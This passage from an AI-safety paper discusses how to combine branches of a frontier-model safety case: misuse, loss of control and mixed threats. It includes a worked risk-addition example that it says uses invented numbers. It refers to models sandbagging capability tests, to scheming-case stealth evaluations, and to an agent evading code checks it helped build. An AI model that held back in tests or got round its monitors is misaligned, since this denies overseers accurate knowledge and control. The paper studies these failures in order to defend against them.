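Rushby's *Compositional Certification* gives a reason for caution about this approach. Rushby knew of no stringent certification regime that endorsed building the assurance of a system from the assurance of its parts. Because components interact, regulators examined the whole system and the inside of every component. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, certified only aeroplanes, engines and propellers, with some weak provisions for smaller components.

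Kelly handles interactions by giving them their own module. If applications A and B run on the same computer, the safety case has one module for A, one for B and one for how they affect each other. This works only if engineers can limit those effects. Bate and Kelly (2003) stress that modular safety arguments require a system designed for properties such as independence. On a shared computer, for example, engineers can stop one application from overwriting another's memory.

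An AI developer cannot separate the branches of its safety case as an aircraft maker can, because they describe the same model in different situations. A new version of the model may affect every branch at once, so the developer benefits less from a modular case. Writing down assumptions and checking them against each other is still useful.

### Conditions for a coherent mixture

Neither Kelly nor Goemans and colleagues give rules for mixing units. The four conditions proposed here extend their work to inability claims.

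Every claim should state its unit, who helps, who opposes, which tools are available and what the baseline is. For a company that releases a model to the public and also uses it internally, the entries might look like this:

| | Misuse | Loss of control | Mixed threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | A technical non-expert with the model | All running copies of the model | A disloyal employee with the model |
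| Helpers | The non-expert | Nobody who intends the harm | The employee |
| Opponents | None counted | None counted | None counted |
| Tools | Whatever $1,000 will buy | Those it has in use or could obtain | The company's tools and the employee's passwords |
| Baseline | The same person with a search engine | None | The same employee without the model |

The row for opponents shows whether a branch contains an inability claim or a control claim. It is a control claim if the branch includes the code reviewers who might catch the employee. A safety case can contain both kinds, but readers need to know which branches depend on the reviewers.

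Kelly advises that a module of a safety case should require only the minimum it needs from other modules, and should specify a result instead of a method. The top level of an AI safety case should therefore require the misuse branch to show that added risk is below a stated limit, not that novices fail a certain trial. The developer could meet this requirement with an inability argument at first, and with safeguards once the model became too capable.

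A developer should use evidence from one branch of the safety case in another only if it states and defends a side-claim that justifies doing so. For example, a model's failure despite an expert's hints can support the loss-of-control branch if the hints did not mislead it and it had enough attempts. To use the same result in the misuse branch, the developer has to argue that a non-expert would contribute nothing more valuable than the hints. That is harder to defend, because a person can also notice when the model goes wrong and tell it to go back.

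A safety case must state the restrictions on a piece of evidence wherever it cites that evidence, as with the note about partitions p and q. If participants in an uplift trial could use the model only through a chat window, every branch that cites the trial should say so. Otherwise, the safety case may use the result to support a claim about a model that runs its own tools.

Mixed threats need their own branch, just as interactions between applications do. RobotCorp's rule that every scenario goes to exactly one branch is stricter than necessary for an upper limit on risk. The developer can safely count a scenario in two branches, since that only overstates the risk, but leaving it out of every branch is dangerous.

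Counting the disloyal employee under both misuse and loss of control may not be enough, because the usual tests in both branches could miss what the employee and a model with its own aims could do together.

A separate branch for mixed threats still covers only those that somebody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about completeness may be the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases. A developer could monitor for unforeseen combinations of people and models after release, as the cyber template does for novel attacks, though that would be a control measure.

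Finally, any change to the model should prompt a review of all branches. Kelly distinguishes local changes, which affect one module, from architectural changes, which affect much of the safety case. Rewriting an application is a local change if the new version still does everything the other modules rely on. Changing how the computer manages memory is architectural, because it may create new ways for any application to interfere with another. A new version of an AI model is closer to an architectural change.

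A review need not repeat every test. Results from volunteers who worked without the model remain valid if the baseline tools are the same. Some changes outside the model affect only part of the safety case. If laboratory equipment becomes cheaper, for example, the developer may have to revise the misuse branch for biological weapons but probably not the loss-of-control branch.

Developers can build a margin into a safety case so that small changes do not require a new one. Buhl and colleagues sketch a margin that allows for a year of expected improvement in scaffolding and prompting, plus some additional training. Once improvements exceed the margin, the developer has to prepare a new case. A combined case needs replacing as soon as improvements exceed the margin of any one branch. If better scaffolds use up the loss-of-control margin in four months, the overall claim lapses then, even if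 the misuse branch would have held for a year.

A company that builds on somebody else's model may not know that a review is due because, as Lee and colleagues point out, the provider may update the model without notice. The company would need either a version that stays fixed or an agreement that the provider will announce changes.

### A worked case

Suppose a developer decides that its model may add at most 1 percentage point to the yearly probability of a catastrophe. The numbers in this example are invented, and this limit would be far too lax for a real catastrophe.

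For misuse, the developer expects 20 attempts a year at a certain attack. Each has a 0.10% chance of success without the model and a 0.12% chance with it. The model adds 0.02 percentage points per attempt, or at most 0.4 percentage points over the year, assuming it doesn't also lead to more attempts. The loss-of-control threat has no baseline to subtract, and the developer puts its whole risk at no more than 0.3%.

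The two figures can be added because both measure how much the model raises the probability of the same level of harm in the same year. The developer could not state the misuse result only as a 1.2-fold increase in the chance of success, because that ratio cannot be added to 0.3%. The developer also could not apply the 1% limit to the total risk from attacks of this kind, because the 20 attempts would carry a risk of about 2% even if the model did not exist.

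Together the two branches come to 0.7%, so the developer concludes that the model is within the limit. A reviewer then notices that nobody has considered a disloyal employee working with a model that has aims of its own. The developer examines this threat and can show only that its risk is no more than 0.5%:

| Branch | Upper limit on added yearly risk | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 0.4% | 0.4% |
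| Loss of control | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Mixed threat | 0.5% | 1.2% |

The total is now above the limit, although every branch is below it. The earlier figure of 0.7% was correct for the two threats it covered, but it was not an upper bound on the risk from the model.

Adding the figures does not require the threats to be independent. For any events A, B and C,

P(A or B or C) ≤ P(A) + P(B) + P(C)

The sum counts a year twice if two of the catastrophes happen in it, so it can overstate the combined risk but never understate it. If each threat had exactly the probability in the table and the threats were independent, the combined risk would be about 1.195% (1 − 0.996 × 0.997 × 0.995). If no two catastrophes ever happened in the same year, it would be 1.2%. If the misuse and loss-of-control catastrophes happened only in years that also had the mixed one, it would be 0.5%.

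With a total of 1.2%, the developer has therefore not shown that the model is within the limit. That is enough for reviewers to reject the safety case, even though it does not prove that the model breaks the limit. The developer could gather evidence that the threats overlap or reduce one of them. For example, restricting what employees can do with the model might bring the mixed threat down to 0.3% and the total to exactly 1%. The mixed branch would then rely on a control measure, and the developer would have to state this in that branch.

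Real estimates would be much less certain than these. Goemans and colleagues kept their limit qualitative for this reason, though they suggest that future work could attach probabilities to claims and carry them up through the argument. Barrett and colleagues do use numbers, but they list as an open weakness that they have not derived their target of 1 in 10,000. Even rough figures would have exposed the missing threat in the example, provided the developer had a branch for it.

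### One testing error in several branches

The sum is a valid upper bound only if the figure for each branch is one too. In the worked case, the figures for misuse and loss of control both depend on the testers having brought out the model's full ability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they did not, in which case the true figures would be 3% for misuse and 4% for loss of control. Including this possibility raises the misuse risk to 0.66% (0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 3%) and the loss-of-control risk to 0.67% (0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 4%). The total is 1.33%, which is above the limit even without the mixed threat.

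The 1.33% would be the same if each branch had its own separate 10% chance of error, but separate errors would invalidate both branches only 1% of the time. A shared error invalidates both 10% of the time and, when it does, leaves a total risk of up to 7%. Two reassuring branches offer little confirmation of each other if both depend on the same tests, or on different tests in which the model held back, though a reviewer may still take each as some confirmation of the other.

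DeepMind's scheming case has a weakness of this kind. Its outside reviewers, Barrett and colleagues, rate it a serious problem that the tests of stealth and of situational awareness use the same proxy evaluation method. They also conclude that the stealth tests are less independent of each other than one might assume from their number.

A combined case should therefore make one explicit claim about elicitation and refer to it in every branch that relies on it. If a reviewer refutes the claim, readers can then see which conclusions depend on it. The claim has to meet the strictest standard that any branch needs. Testers who match a data analyst's skill at prompting may be good enough for a misuse claim about analysts, but a model acting for itself is not limited by that skill. The developer also has to address sandbagging, which it might be able to set aside in a case about misuse only.

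RobotCorp's code checks offer some protection because they examine what the agent writes and don't depend on what it revealed in capability tests. Barrett and colleagues therefore leave sandbagging out of that part of their argument. However, these checks are a form of control, and they can have shared errors of their own. RobotCorp uses several checking tools on the assumption that they miss different things. If the agent helped to build them, they might all miss the same things, so Barrett and colleagues count only tools that the agent did not work on.
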